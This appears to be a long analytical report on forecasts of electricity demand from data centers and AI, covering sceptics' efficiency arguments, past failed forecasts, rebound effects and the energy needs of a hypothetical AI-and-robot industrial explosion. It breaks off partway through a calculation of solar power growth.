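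## The sceptical case: efficiency gains and earlier forecasts that failed

Some energy researchers think that recent forecasts for data centers repeat an old mistake. They include Jonathan Koomey, who studied computers' electricity use at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Eric Masanet, who models the energy use of data centers, and Amory Lovins of the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), an energy research group. Their argument starts from an identity:

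electricity use = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing.

The amount of computing has grown quickly for decades, and forecasters can easily extrapolate that growth from sales or traffic figures. The electricity used per unit of computing has also fallen quickly, but through many separate improvements in chips, software, cooling and server management, which are harder to predict. Forecasters who extend the growth but underestimate the efficiency gains project electricity demand that is far too high.

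### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that computers would revive demand for coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints their article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that computers of all kinds and their manufacture used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

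Huber and Mills had multiplied the number of devices by their assumed power draw, allowing 1,000 watts for a PC and its accessories. Berkeley Lab researchers replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, and that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as there were. Koomey and colleagues then replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), which cut his total for the internet by a factor of eight, to about 36 TWh. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all US office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, accounted for about 3% of electricity use. He also found that national electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year since, although the internet was spreading and the economy was growing faster.

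The forecast failed mainly because its starting figure was too high. For digital equipment to go from 13% to half of grid demand in ten years while other demand stayed flat, its electricity use had to grow by 21% a year. That is fast but not absurd, since use at the world's data centers grew by 17% in 2025. Starting from Koomey's 3%, the same growth would have brought the share to 17%. The actual share did not reach even that level. Data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to the National Association of State Energy Officials (NASEO, 2026), though this figure excludes PCs in homes and offices.

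Mills returned to the subject in *The Cloud Begins With Coal* (2013), where he estimated that the world's information and communications technology used about 1,500 TWh a year. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that publishes his work, now forecasts in *The Rise of AI* that the United States will need 75–100 GW of new generating capacity by 2030 and up to 1,000 TWh more electricity a year for digital demand by the early 2030s. The two upper figures are slightly inconsistent, because 100 GW of power plants running nonstop would produce only 876 TWh a year.

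If other demand stayed level, an extra 1,000 TWh would raise data centers' share of US electricity to about 24%. BloombergNEF, which has no link to the 1999 article, expects a 20% share by 2035, based on a count of actual projects. The failure of the 1999 forecast is a good reason to check the new forecast's inputs, but it does not show that the new forecast is wrong.

### Two forecasts from 2015

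Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, produced the figure that most often replaced Mills's. They worked for Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker. For data centers and networks, they projected data traffic to 2030 and multiplied it by the electricity used per unit of traffic. They assumed that data centers' electricity use per unit would fall by 15% a year in the best case, 10% in the expected case and 5% in the worst. After 2022 they assumed 5% a year in every case, because they thought transistors would become harder to shrink.

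Andrae and Edler projected that communication technology, including the use and manufacture of televisions, phones, networks and data centers, would consume 8% of world electricity in 2030 in the best case and 51% in the worst. Data centers alone would consume 3–13%. They thought that cost would probably prevent the worst case, and expected an outcome between the best case and their middle scenario. Many people quoted the high figures without that warning. Andrae has since lowered his predictions, but the old ones still turn up out of context, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*.

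The Semiconductor Industry Association and Semiconductor Research Corporation published an even more dramatic projection the same year, in *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015). The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* quotes its conclusion that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world was expected to produce.

This projection extrapolated how many times the world's computers switch a bit between 0 and 1, and held the energy per switch at a benchmark value. It also used a formula in which energy use rises faster than performance. Semiconductor Engineering's *Running Out Of Energy?* reports the exponent as about 1.56, so ten times the performance takes 10^1.56, or 36 times, the power. Chris Rowen, then a chief technology officer at the chip-design company Cadence, objected that this formula describes making a single processor faster. Companies mostly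 get more computing by adding processors, which raises power roughly in proportion. With an exponent of 1.0, he said, the crisis would move decades into the future. He also said that specialized chips such as graphics processors, on which AI now runs, can be 10 to 100 times as efficient as general-purpose ones.

Celia Merzbacher, a vice president at the Semiconductor Research Corporation, called the chart "obviously a back-of-the-envelope extrapolation" and said it was meant to prompt research on efficiency. Five years later, the corporation's *Decadal Plan Interim Report* (2020) repeated the warning, saying that the energy used by general-purpose computing was doubling about every three years while world energy production grew by about 2% a year. It added that, if nothing changed, the market would stop the growth in computing long before computing used up the world's energy.

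### Flat electricity use from 2010 to 2018

The sceptics' best evidence is an article that Masanet, Koomey and three colleagues published in *Science* in February 2020. They modelled the world's data centers from the equipment up. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) reports that from 2010 to 2018, compute instances, a measure of how many separate jobs data centers run, rose 6.5-fold, storage capacity 26-fold and data traffic 11-fold. Electricity use rose 6% over the same period, from 194 to 205 TWh.

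Energy per compute instance fell by about 20% a year because several improvements compounded. Servers used a quarter of the energy for the same computing, and companies needed only a fifth as many servers per job because each machine ran several jobs and spent less time idle. Storage drives used about a tenth of the energy per terabyte. Power usage effectiveness, which reflects cooling and other overhead, fell by 25%. Much of this happened because companies closed their own server rooms and rented space in the very large data centers of Google, Amazon and other cloud providers.

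These results also show where Andrae and Edler went wrong. If traffic rose 11-fold and electricity use rose 6%, electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year. The table starts from 194 TWh in 2010 and applies their rates of change in electricity per unit of traffic to the actual growth in traffic.

| Yearly fall in electricity per unit of traffic | Data center electricity use in 2018 |
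|---|---|
| 5% (their worst case) | 1,420 TWh |
| 10% (expected case) | 920 TWh |
| 15% (best case) | 580 TWh |
| 25% (actual) | 205 TWh |

Even the best-case projection would have been nearly three times too high. In *How much energy do data centers use?*, Mytton calls this kind of projection a common error. A network switch draws power according to the number and speed of its ports, however much data passes through them, so it uses less electricity per gigabyte as traffic grows.

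Andrae and Edler's best case may, though, prove about right for 2030. Its figures for traffic and efficiency imply that data centers will use about 1,120 TWh that year, and the IEA now expects about 1,000 TWh. Much of the growth comes from AI, which their model did not include.

According to Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use*, Masanet and his coauthors found enough remaining efficiency potential to absorb one more doubling of computing demand after 2018, and Masanet expected that doubling within three to five years. They never claimed that energy use would stay flat, and Masanet warned of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade", as Tasoff reported in *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date*. Energy use by US data centers had already begun to rise. It held steady at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and grew each year from about 2017,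 according to Mytton in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*. By 2023 it had reached 176 TWh.

### Lovins on AI

Lovins, who argued with Mills in 1999, sees the same thing happening again in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025). He argues that nobody can know how much electricity AI will use, because that depends on how many people will pay for it, how well it works and how efficient it becomes, and these uncertainties multiply. He thinks data centers could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in US electricity use over the rest of the decade, while the IEA projected 62% for 2023–2030.

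Lovins sees the danger as mainly financial. A gas plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, but a data center customer may close or move long before then. He wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance, so that insurers would price the risk of default. He also wants data centers to reduce their load when demand on the grid is high, and to pair new solar, wind and storage with the grid connections of underused gas plants.

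Some of his figures have dated quickly. He cites an estimate that AI would use 11% of data centers' power worldwide in 2025, and elsewhere puts the share at about a quarter. The upper estimate based on Epoch AI's chip counts, 190 TWh, would be 39% of the total.

Lovins's boldest claim is that AI's efficiency "quadruples roughly each year". It comes from a 1999 estimate by the computing pioneer Bill Joy, who thought that by about 2035 computers could solve a trillion times as many AI problems per unit of energy, with hardware and software contributing equally. Lovins reckons that a millionfold improvement was still to come in 2025. Efficiency would have to quadruple every year for ten years to meet Joy's estimate on time, since 4¹⁰ is about a million. The first millionfold improvement took 26 years, with efficiency multiplying by an average of 1.7 each year.

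Better evidence supports a rate not far below his. An Nvidia manager told an interviewer in 2024 that running certain language models had become 100,000 times as efficient in a decade, or 3.2 times a year. The price of AI output at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, though prices are only a rough guide to energy. By some accounts, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the energy needed for training by 90–95%. The energy needed for a fixed task probably falls by a factor of around three a year.

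A chip running at full power draws the same number of watts however efficient its software is. More efficient software lets the chip do more useful work, but it saves electricity only if companies then buy fewer chips or leave some idle, and so far they have bought more.

### Efficiency against demand

Leading AI chips are still becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That is faster than data centers as a whole improved between 2010 and 2018.

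| | Computing per year | Efficiency per year | Power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2010–2018 | 1.26 times | 1.25 times | 1.01 times |
| AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Largest AI data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |

The comparison is loose because the first row counts jobs and the others count calculations, but that mismatch can't explain such a large difference in demand. In the earlier period, computing grew at almost the same rate as efficiency, whereas AI computing grows much faster.

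The middle row is the best guide to AI's total power demand. Its growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The 1.8 may be slightly low, because whole systems have improved more slowly than the best chips. Epoch AI found, in a set of over 500 AI supercomputers, that the leading systems' performance grew 2.5-fold a year while their power demand doubled, which implies efficiency gains of 25% a year.

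At this rate of growth in computing, hardware efficiency would have to improve by 150% a year to keep AI's power demand level. Savings from cooling are also running out. Lovins reports that for every 100 units of energy large data centers used for servers, they used 150 for cooling in 2007 and 56 in 2024. Eliminating the remaining 56 would cut total use by 36%, but AI's recent growth would add back more than that in a year.

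### The rebound effect

When efficiency makes computing cheaper, people use more of it. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose new chips halve both the cost and the electricity of each computation in a data center that draws 100 MW. If the price elasticity of demand for computation has magnitude *e*, use rises by a factor of 2^*e* and the data center then draws 50 × 2^*e* MW.

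| Price elasticity | Use after the price halves | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 71 MW |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 MW |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 141 MW |

Total power falls only if use less than doubles, which means an elasticity below 1.

The size of the rebound depends on how much the price of computing falls. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. If its share is 10%, halving electricity use with other costs unchanged lowers the total cost by 5%. Even with a price elasticity of 1.5, computing use then rises by only 8%, and power demand drops from 100 MW to 54 MW. A large rebound requires more efficient chips that are also cheaper per computation, as each recent generation has been. A power shortage has a similar effect, because companies use any electricity they save to run more chips.

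Spending gives a rough test of whether the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If it is, total spending rises as the price falls, because use grows more than enough to offset the lower price. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has been growing fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold.

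This is consistent with a strong rebound but does not prove one, because AI models also got much better over those years, and a better product attracts customers even at the same price. Investors also paid for part of the computing. A pure rebound would continue for as long as computing gets cheaper, but growth that depends on better models could end if progress slowed.

Recent efficiency gains have not reduced power demand. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If chips became 40% more efficient, power demand rose about 1.9-fold, even though each watt supported about 2.5 times as much work by AI agents.

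NCEA extends the argument to the whole economy. It estimates that if AI adds $10 trillion to US output over a decade, the extra wealth will raise energy use by the equivalent of five billion barrels of oil, far more than AI itself needs. By its own figures, the comparison with AI's needs is doubtful. Five billion barrels of oil contain about 8,500 TWh of energy, and generating 1,000 TWh of electricity a year from gas at 50% efficiency would use that much fuel energy in a little over four years.

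### Energy per query

People often argue that AI's total energy use must be small because each question uses little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A microwave uses more in ten seconds. An average US household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

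ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten such messages a day, they would use about 2.2 TWh a year, or 0.25 GW on average. AI chips worldwide needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, so short chatbot messages probably account for around 1% of AI's power. Most of the rest goes to heavier work. Agents read long inputs, produce long outputs and do much more computation in between, and AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. The small amount of energy a chatbot message uses is a good reason for individuals not to worry about using one, but it is a poor guide to how many power plants the industry will need.

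### How much more efficient chips can get

Conventional computing needs at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature, a physical minimum called the Landauer limit. Semiconductor Research Corporation put the energy of switching one bit in the processors of 2020 at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 3,500 times as much. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in 24 years. They will probably stop well short of it, because switches that use so little energy make too many errors.

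The margin is larger for complete systems. Drew Wingard, chief technology officer of the chip-design company Sonics, pointed out in Semiconductor Engineering that the industry's 2015 chart showed a gap of seven orders of magnitude between actual energy use and the limit. He attributed much of the waste to moving data between memory and processor. SEMI's *AI and Energy* says that sending bits across circuit boards and networks can use far more energy than calculating with them. Engineers can reduce this energy use by stacking memory next to processors and replacing some copper wires with optical links.

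Physical limits are unlikely to stop efficiency gains before 2035, and Andrae and Edler were wrong to expect a sharp slowdown from 2022. Over several decades, however, these limits weaken the sceptical case, which depends on efficiency improving for as long as computing grows.

### What remains of the sceptical case

Sceptics mainly argue that efficiency gains tend to offset growth in computing. This was true from 2010 to 2018 but is not true for AI. It would be true again if AI computing grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 2.5. Chip efficiency could also improve faster than forecasters expect. If it improved by 60% a year for five years instead of 40%, a given amount of computing would need about half as much power as they now assume, though companies might respond by buying more computing.

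The case against extrapolation is stronger. If AI's power demand grew 1.8 times a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would pass the world's present electricity supply, about 3,400 GW on average, in roughly eight years. That date is earlier than the 2040 in the chip industry's forecast and no more believable. Growth will have to slow, and because efficiency gains lag so far behind demand, shortages of money, chips or power are more likely to slow it.

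The sceptics are also right about the cost of building too early. Lovins recounts that US power companies added about 242 GW of gas-fired capacity from 2000 to 2004, partly because they expected the internet to increase demand, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. He cites an RMI review which found that US utilities' ten-year forecasts from 2006 to 2023 were 17% too high on average. If PJM's forecast peak of 222 GW for 2036 were 17% too high, the real peak would be 190 GW, and about half of the growth that PJM is planning for would not occur. But the errors RMI found come mostly from years of flat demand, when planners kept expecting a recovery, and PJM's 2021 forecast, made just before the AI boom, was too low.

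## Energy demand of an economy run by AI and robots

Forecasts based on chips or data centers estimate the electricity that AI itself uses. A small group of researchers thinks this would be the smaller part of demand. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, including building robots, factories and power plants, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Output could then grow as fast as machines could build more machines, and energy use could grow with it. These researchers call this process an industrial explosion.

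The world's total energy use, mostly oil, coal and gas, averages about 20,000 gigawatts (GW). All data centers average 55 GW. Doubling the world's physical output by today's methods would take roughly another 20,000 GW, over 50 times the 370 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for AI in 2031.

### Growth when machines replace workers

A common economic model of production is

output = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3,

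where *L* is labor, *K* is capital (machines and buildings) and *A* is the state of technology. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of only 23%, because the new machines have too few people to run them. Doubling labor and capital together doubles output. No country can manufacture people, but if AI and robots can do their work, a country can build more of both *L* and *K* out of what it produces.

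Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use this model to ask when the world economy would grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth. With no new technology except the AI itself, they find that it would if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, which they put at 10^15 calculations a second. In 2023 that cost about $15,000, so reinvesting 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have saved that much in the past.

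The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold error would delay the result by about eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, and they warn against high confidence in that number.

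### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, divides industrial growth driven by AI and robots into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them more productive, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and a fully automated industrial base could copy itself about once a year with present technology. In the third, microscopic machines that build other machines could copy themselves in days or weeks.

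They expect growth to accelerate within the second stage, because producers learn to make robots more cheaply as they make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the robot population at first doubles every year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The population grows 512-fold in just over five years.

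A reader of the essay objected that a solar-powered factory would need too much energy to copy itself so quickly. This objection matters most for the third stage, which also has the weakest evidence. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* points out that they cannot generate electricity or form large rigid structures, so nothing like them could power an economy.

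### A growth rate from industrial statistics

The one-year doubling time has better support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates it from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses. For example, steelmaking needs ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery needs steel. He uses these figures to calculate how fast the industries together could expand if they put all their output into building more of themselves.

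If an economy made only machines, and $100 billion of them could make $70 billion of new ones a year after replacing those that wear out, the stock would grow by 70% in a year. Today's US economy grows far more slowly because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, and there would be no workers to staff extra factories.

Binder adds robots and AI computing to the tables as ordinary capital goods. He assumes a robot costs $30,000, so one that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The longer technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, finds that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran at the intensity of a wartime emergency. That figure accounts for construction delays and poorer ores. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran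 only at today's hours, doubling would take just over two years, excluding the effects of delays and poorer ores. Reinvesting half of output instead of all of it lengthens Binder's one-year doubling time to about 20 months.

These are maximum rates for an economy already reorganized around heavy industry. Today's economy has too many offices and restaurants and too few machine tools to grow that fast, so Binder also models the transition. Because power plants need so much capital, he expects electricity generation to grow more slowly at first than other sectors, doubling about four years after AGI arrives and again two years later. US plants would generate about 8,900 TWh in the fourth year and 17,700 TWh in the sixth. The first doubling would add roughly four times as much electricity as BloombergNEF expects all US data centers to use in 2035.

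Energy is the tightest bottleneck in these calculations. In Part 4, the shortest doubling time is about seven months with the present mix of fuels. It would be between five and six months if energy were free, and about 17 months if the economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels. Panels that took less energy to make would shorten that last doubling time. Energy therefore slows the explosion in Binder's model but does not prevent it.

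The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job the industrial economy needs. Part 1 acknowledges that the usual prediction of slow growth implies that full automation will not happen, and that this "may be right".

### Shulman on brains and robots

The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument earlier, in two interviews. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), he noted that the human brain runs on 20 watts, which costs a fifth of a cent an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If AI became as efficient, the electricity for an hour of skilled thinking would cost a tiny fraction of a human wage. He expected AI and robots to copy themselves so quickly that output would double every few months, faster than Binder's central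 estimate.

The world's AI chips needed 30 GW at the end of 2025, enough to run 1.5 billion minds at the brain's 20 watts each. Present hardware is much less efficient. The server in Binder's model draws 12 kW and performs 30 × 10^15 calculations a second, which by the estimate above works out to 400 watts per brain, or 20 times what a brain uses. The brain shows that human thought is possible on 20 watts, but engineers may not reach that efficiency. Even at 400 watts, the electricity for each mind would cost only 4 cents an hour, so Shulman's economic argument does not require hardware as efficient as the brain.

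### A billion robots

Part 1 assumes that a working humanoid robot draws about 1 kW. Battery data provide a rough check on this assumption. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in 2026, reports that industrial robots' batteries store about 110 watt-hours per kilogram and that some robots run for only one to two hours on a charge. A 10 kg battery would then supply 0.55 to 1.1 kW. If the robot's AI runs in a data center and draws another 400 watts there, the total is 1.4 kW.

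The energy needed to build a humanoid is harder to estimate. Part 1 gives about 15 MWh per tonne for smelting aluminum, so a 70 kg robot made entirely of aluminum would take about 1 MWh for the metal alone. Motors, batteries and electronics take more. The US economy uses about 0.15 kWh of electricity per dollar of output, and at that rate a $30,000 robot would take 4.6 MWh. The table uses 5 MWh per robot and a five-year lifespan, so factories must replace 200 million robots a year.

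| One billion robots working around the clock | Average power | Electricity per year | Compared with world electricity today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bodies, 1 kW each | 1,000 GW | 8,760 TWh | 29% |
| Data centers that control them, 0.4 kW each | 400 GW | 3,500 TWh | 12% |
| Building replacements, 5 MWh each | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh | 3% |
| Total | 1,514 GW | 13,260 TWh | 44% |

The total is 27 times what all data centers used in 2025, but it is surprisingly modest for the amount of work the robots would do. By the estimate in Part 1, one robot working nearly nonstop replaces about four full-time workers, so a billion could do as much physical work as the entire human workforce. If they worked 2,000 hours a year, as people do, and shared their data centers efficiently, they would use about 3,800 TWh, or 13% of today's world electricity. Even if building a robot took 20 MWh instead of 5, the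 total for nonstop work would rise only to about 16,300 TWh.

Most of the energy would go into producing goods and services rather than powering the robots. A robot workforce as large as the human one, with machines, materials and buildings to match, would roughly double the world's output. At today's energy use per unit of output, that would add about 175,000 TWh of energy use a year, 13 times the electricity used by the robots themselves.

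Data centers would be the smaller part of demand only if AI workers need about as much computing as Binder assumes. The estimate he relies on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. At ten times the central value, the data centers for a billion robots would draw 4 TW, more than the world's present electricity supply. At a hundred times, they would draw 40 TW, twice the world's use of all energy. Efficiency gains of 40% a year would cut the power required by a factor of 29 in ten years, so a high requirement might delay the robots' arrival more than it changed data centers' eventual share of demand. AI companies could also use far more computing than it takes to replace workers, for research or for products that no human workforce could supply.

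### Energy use at 3%, 10% and 30% growth

Since 2000, world GDP has grown by 3.3% a year and energy demand by 1.9%, according to the IEA, so energy per unit of output has fallen by about 1.4% a year. The fall has been larger in rich countries. Their energy use per person has dropped by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has risen by a quarter, so each dollar of output now takes about a third less energy. The record of rich countries is the most obvious objection to assuming that energy use rises with economic growth.

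The table starts from 20 TW. One column assumes that energy per unit of output stays constant, and the next assumes that it falls at the global rate since 2000. The last column assumes that each extra 1% of output takes about 0.7% more energy, a ratio from the IEA's modeling of an AI boom.

| Output growth | After | Constant energy per unit | Falling 1.4% a year | 0.7% more energy per 1% more output |
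|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 10 years | 27 TW | 23 TW | 25 TW |
| 10% a year | 10 years | 52 TW | 45 TW | 39 TW |
| 30% a year | 10 years | 276 TW | 239 TW | 135 TW |
| 3% a year | 20 years | 36 TW | 27 TW | 30 TW |
| 10% a year | 20 years | 135 TW | 101 TW | 77 TW |
| 30% a year | 20 years | 3,800 TW | 2,870 TW | 905 TW |

At 3% growth, savings at the recent pace offset about half of the increase in energy demand over ten years. At 30% growth, they offset very little of it. The offset is larger in the last column, but it requires energy per unit of output to fall by 7% a year, about five times the recent rate, which would halve it within ten years.

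Energy use per dollar would be difficult to cut in the kind of economy Binder describes. Rich countries cut theirs partly by shifting toward services, whereas an economy copying its own industrial base shifts toward metals, machinery and construction. Efficiency cannot improve much in some of those industries. The best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, according to Part 4, and that ratio has barely moved in decades. Energy per unit of output might even rise at first. Replacing engines and boilers with electric motors and heat pumps would save energy but move more of the demand onto the grid.

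Electricity is now about a sixth of the world's energy use. If it kept that share, 30% annual growth for ten years at constant energy use per unit of output would raise average electricity generation from 3.4 TW to about 47 TW. The 20-year figures for 30% growth are illustrative. They approach levels at which waste heat alone would warm the planet, and growth would have to slow before then.

### Growth in services, software or steel

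GDP measures the value of what people buy, and some valuable things take little energy. If AI mainly produced better software, medical advice and entertainment, GDP could grow quickly while steel production and electricity use grew slowly. The 30% row would then greatly overstate energy demand. The IEA's projection of an AI boom is closer to this case.

Binder avoids the problem by forecasting physical output without converting it into GDP. He accepts that human services would become relatively expensive as manufactured goods became cheap, which economists call cost disease, but he thinks this would slow measured GDP rather than physical production. It also means that GDP growth can understate growth in energy use. If goods became so cheap that they made up a small part of spending, physical production and energy use could double in a year when GDP rose by 10%.

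But this growth requires demand for what is produced. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At present energy use per unit, that would require over 200 TW, so ordinary consumer demand could support three or four doublings. Beyond that, his case for continued growth depends on countries and companies reinvesting to avoid falling behind competitors. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production after two years.

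Competition of this kind could drive growth well past what consumers would choose, as arms races have done before. But this is a prediction about politics, which the industrial tables cannot support. Governments might instead agree to slow down, or voters might refuse to have the power plants nearby. Binder replies that profits would draw the factories to whichever place allowed them. That would make a worldwide ban hard to sustain, but we can infer less from it about how fast the first few doublings would happen.

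### Tasks and materials that stay scarce

An economy can automate most of its work and still have to wait for the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much this matters. Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that people must still do, and let AI do all other tasks in unlimited amounts. People then move into the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*),

where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can stand in for another. The more negative it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of the others.

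| Tasks that people must still do | Output with *ρ* = −1 | Output with *ρ* = −2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 times | 89 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |

Binder makes the same point with the last column, where people must still do one task in 20 and output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. That seems reasonable if 5% of tasks remain, but much less so if 25% do, which would allow only a fourfold rise in output. Spread over ten years, a fourfold rise is growth of 15% a year, and over 20 years it is 7%. At constant energy per unit of output, it would raise world energy demand to 80 TW. The tasks AI is slow to learn may well be physical, since it has so far progressed faster with text and code than with robots. Erdil and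 Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the stronger objections to explosive growth, but they still think it unlikely to prevent it.

Materials raise a similar problem. Part 1 finds that building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would largely use up the world's oil. Metals constrain growth less, because mining is only about 1% of output and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Binder proposes replacing oil with solar, batteries and nuclear power, which would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Another commenter thought chip factories would be the tightest bottleneck because of their long lead times and complicated supply chains. Binder replied that they make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail.

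Erdil and Besiroglu treat energy mainly as an upper limit on growth. They say 44,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth and put world energy use at 40 TW, about twice the usual figure. On those numbers, energy use could grow about a thousandfold. They estimate that built-up land could grow roughly a hundredfold, so they allow for at least a hundredfold increase in output. At 30% a year, that increase would take 17 or 18 years, so explosive growth could happen before the limits stopped it. They judge it unlikely that energy, land or capital would prevent explosive growth.

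A distant upper limit on electricity supply is little guide to how fast power plants can be built. China sustained growth in electricity supply of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. A 30% rate would be double that peak and would have to hold for the whole world. One argument is that AI would help with the construction, but no economy has yet come close to that pace.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI feeds back into economic growth, has an even looser energy limit. It caps the world's computing at the amount that the most efficient possible conventional chips could do with 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. That share of sunlight is about 14 million TWh a year, over 450 times the electricity the world generates today. But GATE tracks computing per dollar, not per unit of energy, so its cap allows the same amount of computing on much less efficient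 chips. On H100s, which are about 2,800 times less efficient than the assumed limit, that computing would need 28 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Users can add a fixed supply of land or natural resources to GATE, and the model makes very rapid investment in chips more expensive. It does not model power plant construction separately. Its documentation says that a version in which AI also accelerated general research would probably need limits on energy, heat and raw materials, because growth could otherwise become infinite. Fast growth in GATE is therefore weak evidence that the world could supply the energy that growth would require.

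### The IEA on robots and economic growth

The IEA is much more cautious. It estimates that an AI boom would raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, based on modeling in which AI adds only 1.3–3.8% to world GDP by then. The detailed chapter gives a narrower range for energy, 0.9–2.6%. The IEA cites an outside scenario in which AGI brings growth of 18% a year, but its energy estimates do not include growth near that rate.

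Even these small effects give some support to the idea that data centers are the smaller part. Before subtracting any savings from AI, the narrower range is about 1,700–5,300 TWh, more than the electricity the IEA expects data centers to use in 2035. The IEA considers the estimate too uncertain to include in its main energy scenarios and expects energy policy and technology to matter far more than an AI boom.

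It treats physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machinery, mainly as a matter of industrial competitiveness. Existing AI tools could cut energy costs by 3–10% in heavy industries such as steel and aluminum. Robots are less mature. Industrial humanoids cost at least $100,000, though some manufacturers aim for $20,000–30,000. In many regions, they cannot compete with human labor outside highly standardized work. To work an eight-hour shift on one charge, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy per kilogram, which would take around ten years at the present rate of improvement. Some workplaces could swap batteries, and stationary robots can plug in, so battery capacity is less of an obstacle in factories than on construction sites.

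Investment in physical AI nearly doubled in 2025, and patents have surged, but robot installations have stayed roughly flat. Companies installed about 550,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. If annual installations doubled every year, they would pass a billion in 2035.

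## Physical limits on energy growth, and computing in orbit

An industrial explosion would rely heavily on solar power, because oil would run short early. Sunlight is plentiful, but panels take energy to make and occupy land, and all the energy people use turns into heat.

### How fast solar power can multiply

Energy payback time is how long a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as went into making it. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, puts it at about one year, out of a working life of about 20. Payback is faster at sunnier sites. The institute's earlier figures for rooftop systems, reported in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada.

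Suppose a solar industry with a one-year payback uses all its output to make more panels. In a year, 1 GW of panels generates enough energy to make another 1 GW. But the new panels start generating before the year ends and help to make still more, so the stock doubles in

ln 2 × payback time = 0.69 × 1 year,

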